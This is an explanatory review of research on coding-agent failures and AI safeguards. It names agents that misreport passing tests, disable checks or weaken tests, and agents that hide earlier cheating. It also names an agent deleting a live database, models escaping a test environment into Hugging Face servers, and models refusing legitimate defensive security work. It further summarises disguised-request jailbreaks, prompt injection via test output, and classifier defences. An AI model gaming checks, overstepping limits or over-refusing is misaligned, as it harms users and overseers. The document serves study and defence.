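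Developers also often fix small bugs by hand without saying so, but they are more likely to complain when the agent ignores an instruction. The data from Tang and colleagues therefore probably understate how often agents write faulty code relative to how often they ignore instructions. Developers who publish their logs may also differ from those who work on private company projects.

Developers can't rely on later agents to find what an earlier one hid. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a practitioner's account, describes agents that continue a project without flagging earlier cheating, perhaps because the earlier agent's write-up convinced them. It reports that most such problems occur in large or difficult tasks whose results are hard to check automatically, where developers are also least able to notice them.

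Model judges also miss some problems. Transluce's researchers found an agent's omissions harder to catch than its false statements, because proving an omission means checking the whole transcript. Without the full code, they often could not tell how much a skipped test mattered.

### How these harms differ from what attackers want

An attacker wants the harmful result, such as a working intrusion tool or someone else's data. In an ordinary session, the harm is an unwanted by-product and usually affects the developer first, so the developer has good reason to stop the agent and repair the damage. The attackers in Talos's logs instead used their corrections to make the attack work.

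Refusal training offers little protection here, because the request is legitimate and the damaging step is often a routine command. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) cites a practitioner's report of a Cursor agent, running a Claude model, that deleted a company's live database in nine seconds. The backups were also deleted, because the company kept them in the same place. Developers sometimes want a database deleted, so a model that always refused would be of little use, but this agent acted without confirmation from a person.

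Other people can be harmed too. A false report that tests have passed may let broken code reach customers, and exporting personal records without anonymising them harms the people in the records. In an extreme case in July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers. This was not an ordinary session, because the test called for finding exploits and OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals. But nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, and the intrusion was the kind a criminal might have carried out.

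### The drive to finish

Wu and colleagues attributed Internal Safety Collapse to pressure to complete the task, which could also explain much of what goes wrong in ordinary sessions. The evidence supports some parts of this idea better than others.

There is good evidence that agents take shortcuts to reach a visible measure of success. The public-score experiment shows this directly, and the effect of the user's tone suggests that agents take shortcuts sooner when the user is insistent. Rogero also cites a benchmark in which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes started when the tasks became harder. In Transluce's sessions, agents often described disabling a check as "pragmatic" before they did it, though a model's stated reason may not be the real one.

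Some evidence also suggests that training strengthens the habit. Training reinforces shortcuts that earn high scores. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, lists shortcuts that can satisfy an automatic check, such as looking up a published fix, weakening the tests or writing code that works only on the visible tests. Rogero describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the model o3 increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions as training progressed.

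The claim that this habit causes most everyday failures is conjecture. The announcement of the 3,607 incidents attributes both overeagerness and false claims of success to training rewards, but it tests neither explanation. Tang and colleagues suggest more cautiously that rewards may favour correct code over honest reporting, because correctness is easier to measure. Their data can't settle the matter, because for misreporting, the failure most suggestive of a drive to finish, the logs showed no cause in 48% of cases.

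Some failures don't come from rushing to finish, such as when an agent keeps asking for confirmation after being told to stop. In the value-conflict experiment, the agent could complete each request whether or not it followed the instruction. In 44% of the episodes in which an agent misread what the developer wanted, the developer had left out something important.

The link to harmful content is even weaker. A model that invents a test result and a model that writes prohibited text to satisfy a validator both do what the task seems to need, but possibly for different reasons. None of these studies changed how a model was rewarded and then measured both behaviours.

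## Comparing legitimate and malicious requests side by side

Attackers' logs and developers' session records come from different people doing different work, so comparing them can't show whether a model could tell the two groups apart when both make the same request. That depends on whether the request itself contains any sign of who is asking.

Some malicious requests contain signs of harmful intent. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) disguised 100 harmful requests with eight known jailbreak methods and tested whether a filter would catch them. The filter was a second copy of the model being tested. It scored each request from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless) and let it through if it scored at least 2. They repeated the test on 11 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five of the methods leave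 conspicuous traces, such as encoded text or orders to ignore earlier instructions, and on average the filters passed 0.2 to 15.6% of those requests. The other three make a request read like an ordinary question about history, staff training or fiction, and the filters passed 50 to 75% of those.

A model can also be fooled by a disguised request even if it recognises the disguise when asked to judge the request. One method that hid requests in code succeeded 61% of the time without a filter, but only 2% of its requests got past one.

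Xu and colleagues then built an attack in which another model writes a detailed, ordinary-looking request around the harmful aim. The filters let through 95.6% of these requests in one version of the attack and 87.5% in the other. Without the filter, the two versions produced unsafe answers 95.3% and 91.3% of the time. The judge, GPT-4, counted an answer as unsafe if it contained any information someone could plausibly misuse, so these rates are weak evidence of whether the answers would help an attacker.

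The experiment doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title that the intent behind such requests is indistinguishable. Models rated how closely the eight older methods resembled normal requests, but nobody rated the new attack, and no people checked the models' ratings. When Xu and colleagues gave a filter a description of the attack, the filter let through only 4 to 28% of requests from the first version, so those requests had something recognisable in common.

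The filter may have recognised traces of the method, or it may have become suspicious of any detailed message about a sensitive subject, which honest people also send. Only a test on harmless requests could separate these explanations, and Xu and colleagues did not run one. The filter's false-positive rate is therefore unknown. (A filter that blocked everything would have done even better on their test.)

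Xu and colleagues' more basic point, that no one can tell an attacker from an honest user by identical text, doesn't depend on the experiment. They acknowledge that a model might still give both a useful answer that leaves out the dangerous detail.

### What people want models to answer

Xu and colleagues also asked 95 people whether a model should answer seven requests that an honest person might send. They told respondents that refusing could turn away honest users and that answering could help malicious ones. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each option.

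| Request and stated reason | Refuse | Not sure | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaslighting tactics, to check whether someone is using them | 12.6 | 37.9 | 49.5 |
| Common scams, to check whether the user's parents fell for one | 13.7 | 32.6 | 53.7 |
| How scammers get personal data, to prevent a leak | 14.7 | 28.4 | 56.9 |
| How a thief carried out a burglary in the news, from curiosity | 23.1 | 29.5 | 47.4 |
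| How hackers broke into a website in the news | 34.7 | 42.1 | 23.2 |
| How someone made a bomb in a school laboratory | 66.3 | 21.1 | 12.6 |
| Names of pornographic sites, to block them for a child | 72.6 | 17.9 | 9.5 |

Respondents were most lenient towards the three users who wanted to protect themselves or their parents. But the user who wanted to block pornographic sites also had a protective reason, and more respondents supported refusing that request than any other. Each topic came with only one reason, so the survey can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the reason. With 95 respondents, each percentage also has a margin of error of up to about 10 points.

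The question about hacking had the largest share of unsure respondents, so a developer of safeguards could not settle this case by following the opinion of the 95 people surveyed.

In a separate question, 66.3% said that a model had refused a request they considered legitimate. The experience is common among the respondents, but the figure doesn't measure how often it happens, because someone who has sent thousands of requests would answer yes after a single such refusal.

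### Requests for programs and requests for knowledge

The survey's hacking question asked for an explanation, which is useful only to a person who can apply it. Someone could instead ask for a program that breaks into websites, which would be ready to run. Young and Moody (2026) argue in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* that tests of refusal should keep these two kinds of request separate.

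Researchers took 3,133 requests from four public test collections and had five language models label each one as asking for either a working program or knowledge. Each request received the label that most of the models chose, and all five agreed on 69.3% of the requests. After a final quality check, the resulting dataset contained 1,554 requests for programs and a comparison set of 388 requests for knowledge.

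Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, extended the bank to 6,675 requests from eight collections, of which 4,748 asked for programs and 1,923 for knowledge. They also changed the panel of judges, and the two panels' majority labels matched on 94.45% of the 3,133 requests that both had labelled. They say the panels had no judge in common, but Qwen3-Coder-Next appears in both lists. Even with only four new judges out of five, the result is good evidence that the distinction doesn't depend on one panel. But all the judges were language models, so people might label the requests differently.

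Young and Moody measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The first bank scored 0.876 and the second 0.767.

Kappa can be misleading when nearly every item has the same label. If two judges each label 99% of requests as asking for programs, they would agree 98.02% of the time by chance, so an actual agreement of 98% would give a kappa of about −0.01. Four of the eight collections had this problem, with kappas near zero even though average agreement was between 85.0% and 98.9%.

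The labels describe the requested output, not the requester's purpose. One of the eight collections, Scam2Prompt, supplied 1,377 innocent-looking developer requests that lead models to put links to scam sites in their code. An honest developer could send any of these requests and would want the code without the scam link. A test that counted only refusals would give a model a better score for refusing to help that developer.

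Another 1,995 requests came from ASTRA, a collection that presents malicious aims as penetration tests, compliance audits or security research. Its creators explained the malicious intent of each request in an attached note. Together, these two collections make up half the bank, so a reader may need more than the wording to recognise many of its requests as malicious.

### How mixing the two distorts refusal rates

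*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen test collections of 100 to 12,662 requests each. Some collections specify whether their requests are for programs or knowledge, some leave this unclear, and some mix the two without labels.

The mixture matters because models may treat requests for knowledge and requests for programs differently. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished tests of thirteen coding models, which refused nearly all the requests for harmful knowledge but fewer of the matching requests for programs. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across the models. If programs are the more dangerous output, models should refuse those requests more often. The gap would fit the idea of mismatched generalisation if safety training contained more harmful questions than harmful programming tasks, but outsiders cannot check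 the tests.

Such a gap can distort comparisons. In a made-up example, model A refuses 95% of requests for knowledge and 50% of requests for programs, while model B refuses 75% of each.

| Collection | Model A's refusal rate | Model B's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% knowledge, 20% programs | 86% | 75% |
| 20% knowledge, 80% programs | 59% | 75% |

Model A looks safer on the first collection and model B looks safer on the second, although neither model has changed. Anyone choosing a coding agent would care mainly about the program requests, and B refuses more of those.

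Refusal rates can still be distorted when requests for programs are separated from requests for knowledge. In the first bank's paper, Young and Moody cite RMCBench, a collection that asks only for malicious code. Eleven models refused 28.71% of its requests on average, but only 11.52% when the task was to complete or translate existing code. A collection's refusal rate therefore also depends on its mix of task structures.

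### Testing refusals and testing for security bugs

Many benchmarks described as measuring "code security" give a model an ordinary programming task, such as building a login page, and check whether the code contains a flaw an attacker could exploit. They don't measure refusals. The person asking is honest, and any harm is accidental.

A model can do well on tests of malicious requests and badly on tests of ordinary ones, or the reverse. It might refuse every request for malware but write login pages that are easy to break into, or it might write secure login pages but also write malware when asked. A refusal is the desired response to a malware request, but it doesn't help a developer who needs a login page.

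Legitimate and malicious requests are easy to confuse. In the first bank's paper, Young and Moody list RealSec-bench among benchmarks of malicious code, but their review excludes it because it tests whether models avoid security flaws when answering harmless requests.

### Malicious and permitted requests in one evaluation

Companies sometimes publish results for malicious and legitimate requests together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports tests of models as coding agents inside Claude Code. In these tests, 61 prompts asked for things Anthropic prohibits, such as malware or software for secretly monitoring someone. Another 61 asked for sensitive but permitted work, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities or analysing the output of a penetration test. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times.

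| Claude model | Assisted with dual-use and benign requests (%) | Refused malicious requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 99.7 | 83.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 99.0 | 90.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.4 | 90.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 90.7 |

A model can help with more permitted requests without refusing fewer malicious ones. Sonnet 5 helped with the fewest permitted requests, and Mythos 5 helped with more while refusing as many malicious ones. Other comparisons suggest a trade-off. Opus 5 helped with the most permitted requests but refused the fewest malicious ones, and Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones.

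Small differences in the table mean little. Each of the 61 permitted prompts was run ten times, and Mythos 5.1 failed to help in about 10 of the 610 runs. A single prompt failing every time would be enough to produce that result. Repeating a prompt gives a better estimate for that prompt, but it doesn't make the set more representative of what people ask.

Anthropic also combined dual-use and benign requests into one figure, so the card doesn't show whether dual-use requests, where over-refusal is most likely, were refused more often. The evaluation compares different requests, not the same request from different people. Testing a website for vulnerabilities counts as permitted, but one of the operators in Talos's logs asked for that while falsely claiming to own the site.

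The figures describe models without the classifiers that Anthropic adds for the public. To test those classifiers, Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity conversations and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these conversations than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. A member of the public using Fable 5.1 for security work will therefore probably be stopped more often than the 98.4% suggests.

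One of Anthropic's rules treats the material in a request as a clue to who is asking. Fable 5.1 may search source code for vulnerabilities, but its classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches users. Defenders usually have the source code of their own systems, while attackers often don't. This clue is harder to fake than a sentence claiming permission, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is imperfect, because attackers can read open-source code and some honest researchers have only the compiled program.

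### Defenders whose work models refuse

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate security work, using 2,390 prompts from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams there defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them.

All three models date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The researchers detected refusals by matching patterns in the text and counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals, so the rate of outright refusal was probably lower than 12.2%.

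Models refused most often in some of the most important work. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system harder to attack), 34.3% about analysing malware and 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, but none about reading logs.

Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, which seems doubtful. Their percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained such words, so the comparison group is nearly everything else the students asked.

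The words alone also predicted refusals poorly. A classifier given only whether a prompt contained these words or a claim of permission had an AUC of 0.572, barely better than guessing. One that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt reached 0.827. The models seem to have responded to a general resemblance to harmful requests, which is hard for defenders to avoid because their work involves attacks.

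Surprisingly, models refused more often when students mentioned that they were on the defending team or in a competition (21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% otherwise). Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims of permission with jailbreaks. But students may have mentioned permission mainly when their request sounded dangerous, in which case the request could have caused both the claim and the refusal.

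To check, the researchers removed the claims of permission from refused prompts and tried again. The group's refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which supports their explanation. But if they retried only the refused prompts, the rate could not have gone up, and part of the fall may be chance because models sometimes answer differently on a second attempt. Their highest refusal rate, 50.0% for prompts with both a suspicious word and a claim of permission, appears to be based on only about ten prompts.

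Attackers in Talos's logs often got help after claiming permission. However, they could keep trying, while each competition prompt was a single message, and the models and claims also differed. If both patterns hold more widely, an unverified claim could count against an honest defender who makes it once and still help an attacker who persists.

The Russian-language article *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026) summarises what security researchers told TechCrunch in July 2026. An employee of a company that makes smartphone components said that the model stopped as soon as it recognised a security task. Some researchers reported that the same request could get a full answer, a reduced one or a refusal on different days, even after the provider had verified them. Others did not find the filters much of an obstacle because they used AI only for preparatory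 work, such as explaining unfamiliar code.

Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explained that researchers often can't tell whether a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it, because the flaw may be impossible to reach in practice. Refusing to write exploits can therefore hinder defenders, who may need the same exploit an attacker wants.

Refusals can also push defenders towards other tools. Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, said that the restrictions drive law-abiding specialists to open Chinese models such as GLM. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, named for the disadvantage such refusals create, advises organisations to monitor how often their models refuse. Talos had also concluded from the attackers' logs that safeguards gave little protection. Safeguards could both hinder defenders and fail to stop attackers if they respond mainly to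 how a request sounds, because attackers can reword their requests more easily than defenders can change the work they need to do.

Researchers who study refusals run into the same problem. When Young and Moody labelled their second bank, one judge's provider rejected 123 of the 6,675 requests on policy grounds, although the judge only had to classify them.

### When attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent requests if attacks are rare. If 100 of a million requests are malicious, a detector that catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones will flag 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 innocent ones.

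| | Malicious | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, or 0.94%. In general, if a share *m* of requests is malicious, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of correct flags is

*dm*/(*dm* + *f*(1 − *m*)).

Reducing false alarms would raise the share of correct flags much more than catching more attacks would. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, only 0.99% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would make about 8.7% of flags correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one innocent request in 10,000.

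The detector could also look only at requests about security. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, including all 100 attacks. With the same error rates, the detector would flag 95 attacks and 99 innocent requests, so about half of its flags would be correct. But innocent security requests look much more like attacks than recipe requests do, so the detector would probably flag a larger share of them. If it wrongly flagged 12.2% of them, the share that models refused in the student competition, only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

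Real figures for the share of malicious requests are hard to find. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure isn't a false-alarm rate, because it includes correct flags and covers other subjects, such as biology. But if the safeguards triggered in 5% of a million sessions and only 100 sessions were malicious, at most 0.2% of the triggers could be correct. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release, makes a similar point. Its author urged Anthropic to reduce interruptions because the vast majority of requests aren't malicious.

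A detector can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. The one in the example wrongly flags about 105 innocent requests for every attack it catches. If every flagged request is refused, the detector is worth using when stopping one attack matters more than avoiding about 105 mistaken refusals. Those refusals are easy to accept to stop a biological weapon, but harder to accept to stop a script that scans a website. Mistaken flags also do less harm when the response to a flag is milder than refusal. Fable 5, for example, passes flagged requests to a less capable model, which can still answer them.

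### Judging the output or the person

One response to this difficulty is to judge a request only by how much harm the answer could do, without guessing who is asking. An exploit is equally dangerous whether the person who receives it told the truth or lied, and a rule about outputs gives nobody a reason to lie. It also treats honest users equally, since a student with no employer to vouch for them gets the same answer as a consultant at a large company. OpenAI's safe-completion training takes roughly this approach.

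Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) gives another reason to limit what AI offers to everyone. Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know how to destroy bridges, but few do, because the long training that teaches these skills also instils a moral code. AI can give the same abilities to people without that training. The argument is strong, but it also suggests that who is asking matters, because society lets doctors learn about poisons.

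The argument for judging the person is that many outputs aren't harmful or harmless in themselves. An exploit can confirm that a patch works or break into a hospital, and inspecting the code won't show which will happen. If a provider refuses everyone, defenders lose a tool that attackers may get elsewhere. Campbell and colleagues therefore want models to consider intent and authorisation, using the longer conversation and not just what users say about themselves. Evidence gathered over many requests can help, and so can vetted-access programmes. For instance, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards, the looser one for organisations that apply.

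A simple calculation shows where the two positions actually disagree. Let *q* be the probability that the person asking is malicious, *B* the benefit of an answer to an honest user and *H* the harm if a malicious user gets it. Answering does more good than harm on average if

(1 − *q*)*B* > *qH*, or *q* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

Suppose a working exploit has *B* = 1 and *H* = 99. The provider should then answer only if the chance that the requester is malicious is below 1%. If 5% of the people who ask for such exploits are malicious, the provider should refuse the public, but it could still help a vetted group in which the figure is 0.1%, so the decision depends on who is asking.

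The requester's identity hardly matters when a request is very dangerous or nearly harmless. If *H* is a million times *B*, as it might be for a weapon that could kill thousands, the chance of malice would have to be below about one in a million, and no realistic check could establish that. If *H* is no larger than *B*, the provider should answer unless the person is more likely than not to be malicious. Judging the output therefore works best in these two cases, and context and identity are most useful for the dual-use work in between, which includes much of cybersecurity.

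Nobody knows *q*, *B* or *H* precisely, and context helps only if it is reliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Accepting such claims does little to distinguish legitimate users from attackers, because an attacker can make the same claim. Formal checks are stronger, but stolen accounts and dishonest professionals can defeat them.

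A partial answer can sometimes avoid the choice by reducing *H* more than *B*. For example, a model could explain a flaw and write the patch without writing the exploit. That would be enough for many developers, but Anley's researchers need the exploit to check whether the flaw is real.

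## Trials of safeguards on attacks and on ordinary work

A safeguard's record against attacks means little without its record on legitimate work. Both results depend on which requests researchers choose. If the legitimate requests have nothing to do with security, the safeguard will seem to interfere with them very little. More demanding trials use legitimate requests that resemble the attacks, because providers have trouble telling the two apart.

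### Restating a request in plain language

Models rarely refused malicious programming tasks once Chen and colleagues had rewritten them as engineering specifications. They also built a defence, SpecReveal, that reverses the rewriting. A helper model reads the request and describes in ordinary language what the finished program would do. A judge model then scores the risk of both the original request and the description, and SpecReveal uses the higher score. It rejects the request if that score is above a set threshold and asks for a review if it is above only a lower one.

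In a harmless case, a specification might define an input called "site elevation", a lookup function and an output in degrees. The helper would describe this as a program that gives the boiling point of water at a chosen altitude.

SpecReveal's headline detection rate of 96.88% covers only attacks. To measure false alarms as well, Chen and colleagues paired 100 attack prompts with 100 harmless programming requests from the same categories. Each cell in the table gives the number of attacks caught, then the number of harmless requests flagged.

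| Judge | Original request only | Description only | Either (SpecReveal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15 / 0 | 35 / 0 | 40 / 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 46 / 13 | 63 / 0 | 71 / 13 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 97 / 37 | 93 / 49 | 100 / 49 |
| o4-mini | 90 / 12 | 88 / 18 | 98 / 21 |

With o4-mini, the main judge, SpecReveal caught 98 attacks and flagged 21 harmless requests. o4-mini caught 90 from the original wording alone. This is surprising because the researchers had generated these prompts to work against o4-mini, which had often responded with malicious code. Apparently a model can recognise a harmful specification when asked to judge it and still implement it when asked to. Yong and Bach found much the same in reasoning models.

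With the plain description added, the judge therefore caught eight more attacks but raised nine more false alarms. If about one request in a thousand were an attack, the description would add more than 1,000 false alarms for each extra attack caught. It was more helpful to the two weakest judges, which caught 25 more attacks without flagging any more harmless requests. The description seems most useful when the judge can't interpret a specification.

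Spotlighting, a simpler method that marks the user's text as material to examine instead of instructions to follow, performed almost as well. With the same judge, it caught 94 attacks and flagged 14 harmless requests. WildGuard, a ready-made safety classifier, caught 27 attacks and flagged 25 harmless requests, so it barely distinguished between the two.

SpecReveal doesn't seem to flag harmless requests more often when they are written as specifications. In a further test it flagged 17.3% of 104 harmless specifications and 19.2% of 104 harmless plain requests. Most of the false alarms in the paired test involved tasks that malware also performs, such as network administration or keeping a program running in the background. A stricter setting, which rejects a request only if both scores are high, flagged 1.9% of the harmless specifications but caught only 80 of the 100 attacks.

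SpecReveal mainly burdens the developers who do such work, though the provider also pays for three extra model calls on every request. It is meant to stop attackers who disguise a harmful job and send it all at once. It checks each request separately, so it can't detect a job spread across many requests, and it does nothing to prevent accidents. Chen and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

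### Security rules in the system prompt

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model usually can't retrain that model, but it can add security rules to the system prompt. In *SkillShield*, a model writes these rules from known attacks, or from records of an unprotected agent complying with an attack. The rules are then in the agent's context at every step.

The researchers tested six models on harmful tasks that required running commands in an isolated environment. A general policy written from known attacks cut the attack success rate from 67.4% to 43.6%. It did better on requests to write malware, where the average severity, as scored by a model, fell from 3.37 to 0.58 out of 10. Harmful commands may be harder for a policy to cover because they often look like routine maintenance.

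Narrower policies, each covering a single type of threat, gave more protection and reduced the attack success rate to 14.5%. However, an operator would have to know in advance which threat to expect, which might be possible for an agent with one narrow job but isn't for a general coding assistant.

The classifier Llama Guard 3 did about as well as the general policy against the harmful commands, 42.7% of which still succeeded. It refused none of the 731 ordinary software tasks, compared with 0.14% under the policy. The advantage of written rules is therefore mainly that they require less computation. They add at most 2,400 tokens to each model call, while Llama Guard requires running a second model with 8 billion parameters.

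Under a general policy written from recorded failures, GPT-OSS-120B refused only 0.1% of the harmful tasks but completed only 7.4% of them. In nearly all the other cases it tried and failed. The policy may have interfered with the model's work in general, in which case it would also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. The experiment can't rule this out, because on ordinary tasks it measured only how often the model refused.

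Written rules also work only if the model follows them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules in CLAUDE.md files, which hold a project's standing instructions for Claude Code. The study looked for controls built into the harness that matched each rule and could block an action whatever the model decided. Based on a human check of 180 rules, only 4.4% had one. (An automatic classifier had put the figure at 16.6%, but it credited many rules with controls that the human reviewers rejected.)

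This gap matters for accidents as well as attacks. Tang and colleagues found that the most common failure in ordinary sessions was breaking an explicit instruction. A written rule against deleting a database may not stop an agent that loses track of the rule, but a harness that denies the command will. The drawback is that the developer has to approve or run the command personally when a deletion is legitimate.

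### Planted instructions and legitimate counterparts

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested written rules using malicious and legitimate actions that closely resembled each other. The trials covered planted instructions (prompt injection), not malicious users.

In each trial, an agent ran a failing test whose output contained an instruction to take some action. The researchers paired ten malicious actions with ten legitimate ones delivered in the same way. In one pair, for example, the requested software package was either untrusted or needed by the project. The researchers ran each action 15 times for each combination of model and set of rules, so every percentage below covers 150 runs.

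| Rules in the system prompt | Model | Malicious actions completed (%) | Legitimate actions completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7 | 100 |
| General warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0 | 88.7 |
| Explicit policy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 | 60.7 |
| Explicit policy | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3 | 20.7 |

The general warning told agents that test output might contain unsafe instructions and that they should reject harmful ones. It let agents complete most legitimate work but gave little protection against attacks. The explicit policy listed forbidden actions, such as reading secrets, changing permissions or sending local information elsewhere. It stopped most attacks, but under it GPT-5.4-mini failed to complete about four in five legitimate actions.

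The policy worked best when the malicious action looked different from the legitimate one. One attack told the agent to repeat a step up to 100 times, while its legitimate counterpart needed the step once. In both models, a rule against open-ended or prescribed repetition stopped every attack without blocking any legitimate work. But when the action was to give a new key access to a server, both models declined every time, whether the key belonged to an attacker or to the project's build system. The two actions differ only in who owns the key, and the rule didn't distinguish between owners.

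A policy can even allow more harmful work than legitimate work. Under one such policy, GPT-5.4-mini still deleted the agent's history files in 8 of 15 malicious runs but cleared old cache files in none of the 15 legitimate runs.

Fu and colleagues wrote the explicit policy knowing which attacks they would use, so it would probably protect less well against new ones. The legitimate instructions, like the attacks, came from test output, not from the user. An agent that refuses to grant server access because of an instruction in test output is arguably being careful, so the figures may overstate how much legitimate work the policy would block.

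Even so, the result differs sharply from SkillShield's 0.14%. The two studies used different models, policies and legitimate tasks. SkillShield used ordinary software tasks, while Fu and colleagues used tasks that closely resembled the attacks. A low refusal rate on ordinary tasks is therefore poor evidence that a safeguard will allow legitimate work by system administrators or security staff.

Fu and colleagues suggest recording which part of a system produced a message and limiting the actions that message can trigger. A message from a test could then report a fault but couldn't get an agent to change someone's login keys. They haven't tried this approach.

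### Reading the request and the answer together

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written set of rules about what a model may and may not help with. Anthropic uses the rules to generate example conversations, then trains the classifiers on them. The first version had one classifier for requests and another for answers. This version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

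The 2026 version replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the question and answer together while the model is still writing and can stop it partway. The question is needed to tell whether an answer such as "Add two more spoonfuls and wait an hour" is about bread or something dangerous.

In the first test, the exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the older pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by first screening exchanges with a probe on the model's own activations. The probe reuses calculations the model has already made, so it adds almost no compute. Out of 100,000 exchanges, it sends about 5,500 to the exchange classifier, and their combined score leads to about 50 refusals.

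The table compares four versions. "Serious vulnerabilities" are attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusal rate on live traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
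| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

Anthropic says the final version adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design themselves and found that it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the final version's rate of 0.05% is a drop of about a third. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, which is measured from the 0.38% in the original paper. The two versions between the older design and the final one refused less traffic than the final one.

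Testers also found too few vulnerabilities to show that the final version is the most secure. They found one in 198,000 attempts, whereas they would have found about 3.7 at the first version's rate and about 1.7 at the third version's. The difference could reflect a real improvement or luck.

The 0.05% is an average over all users, from a month in which the classifiers scored live traffic without blocking it. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists probably have more requests wrongly flagged than other users. The tests didn't cover malicious code.

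### Checking the files an agent writes

A chatbot's answer is all in its reply, but a coding agent might write its work to a file and finish with a message such as "The table is complete and all checks pass." A classifier that read only that message would miss any harmful content in the table. In the workflows that Wu and colleagues built, the harmful content went into the data.

*SkillShield* points out that a filter protects only the channels where it is installed. For an agent, these must include the text it passes to its tools and the files it leaves behind. Checking the finished file also covers anything a program added to it while running.

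A check that runs after the agent has executed a file can report damage but can't prevent it. Checking before execution causes delays. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about processor design, describes how OpenAI sometimes runs its safety model in parallel with the main one to keep responses fast. It also notes that OpenAI monitors all tool use in the public version of its Astra model, which takes significant computing power.

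File checks would sometimes block honest work, because the same text could be test data in one project and the intended product in another. The trials described here did not measure how many attacks these checks would catch or how many legitimate files they would block. The argument for file checks is that a classifier limited to the final reply doesn't check the contents of files.

### Vetted access for security work

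The safeguards above use text to infer a user's purpose. A company can also verify who the user is and relax its safeguards for people it approves. This is mainly meant to reduce over-refusal by letting defenders do work that the classifiers would otherwise block.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Target for a decision |
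|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | None set |

Individuals prove their identity with an official photo document and sometimes a live selfie. Penetration testing firms need recognised accreditation or similar evidence. A small firm without it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide proof of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government.

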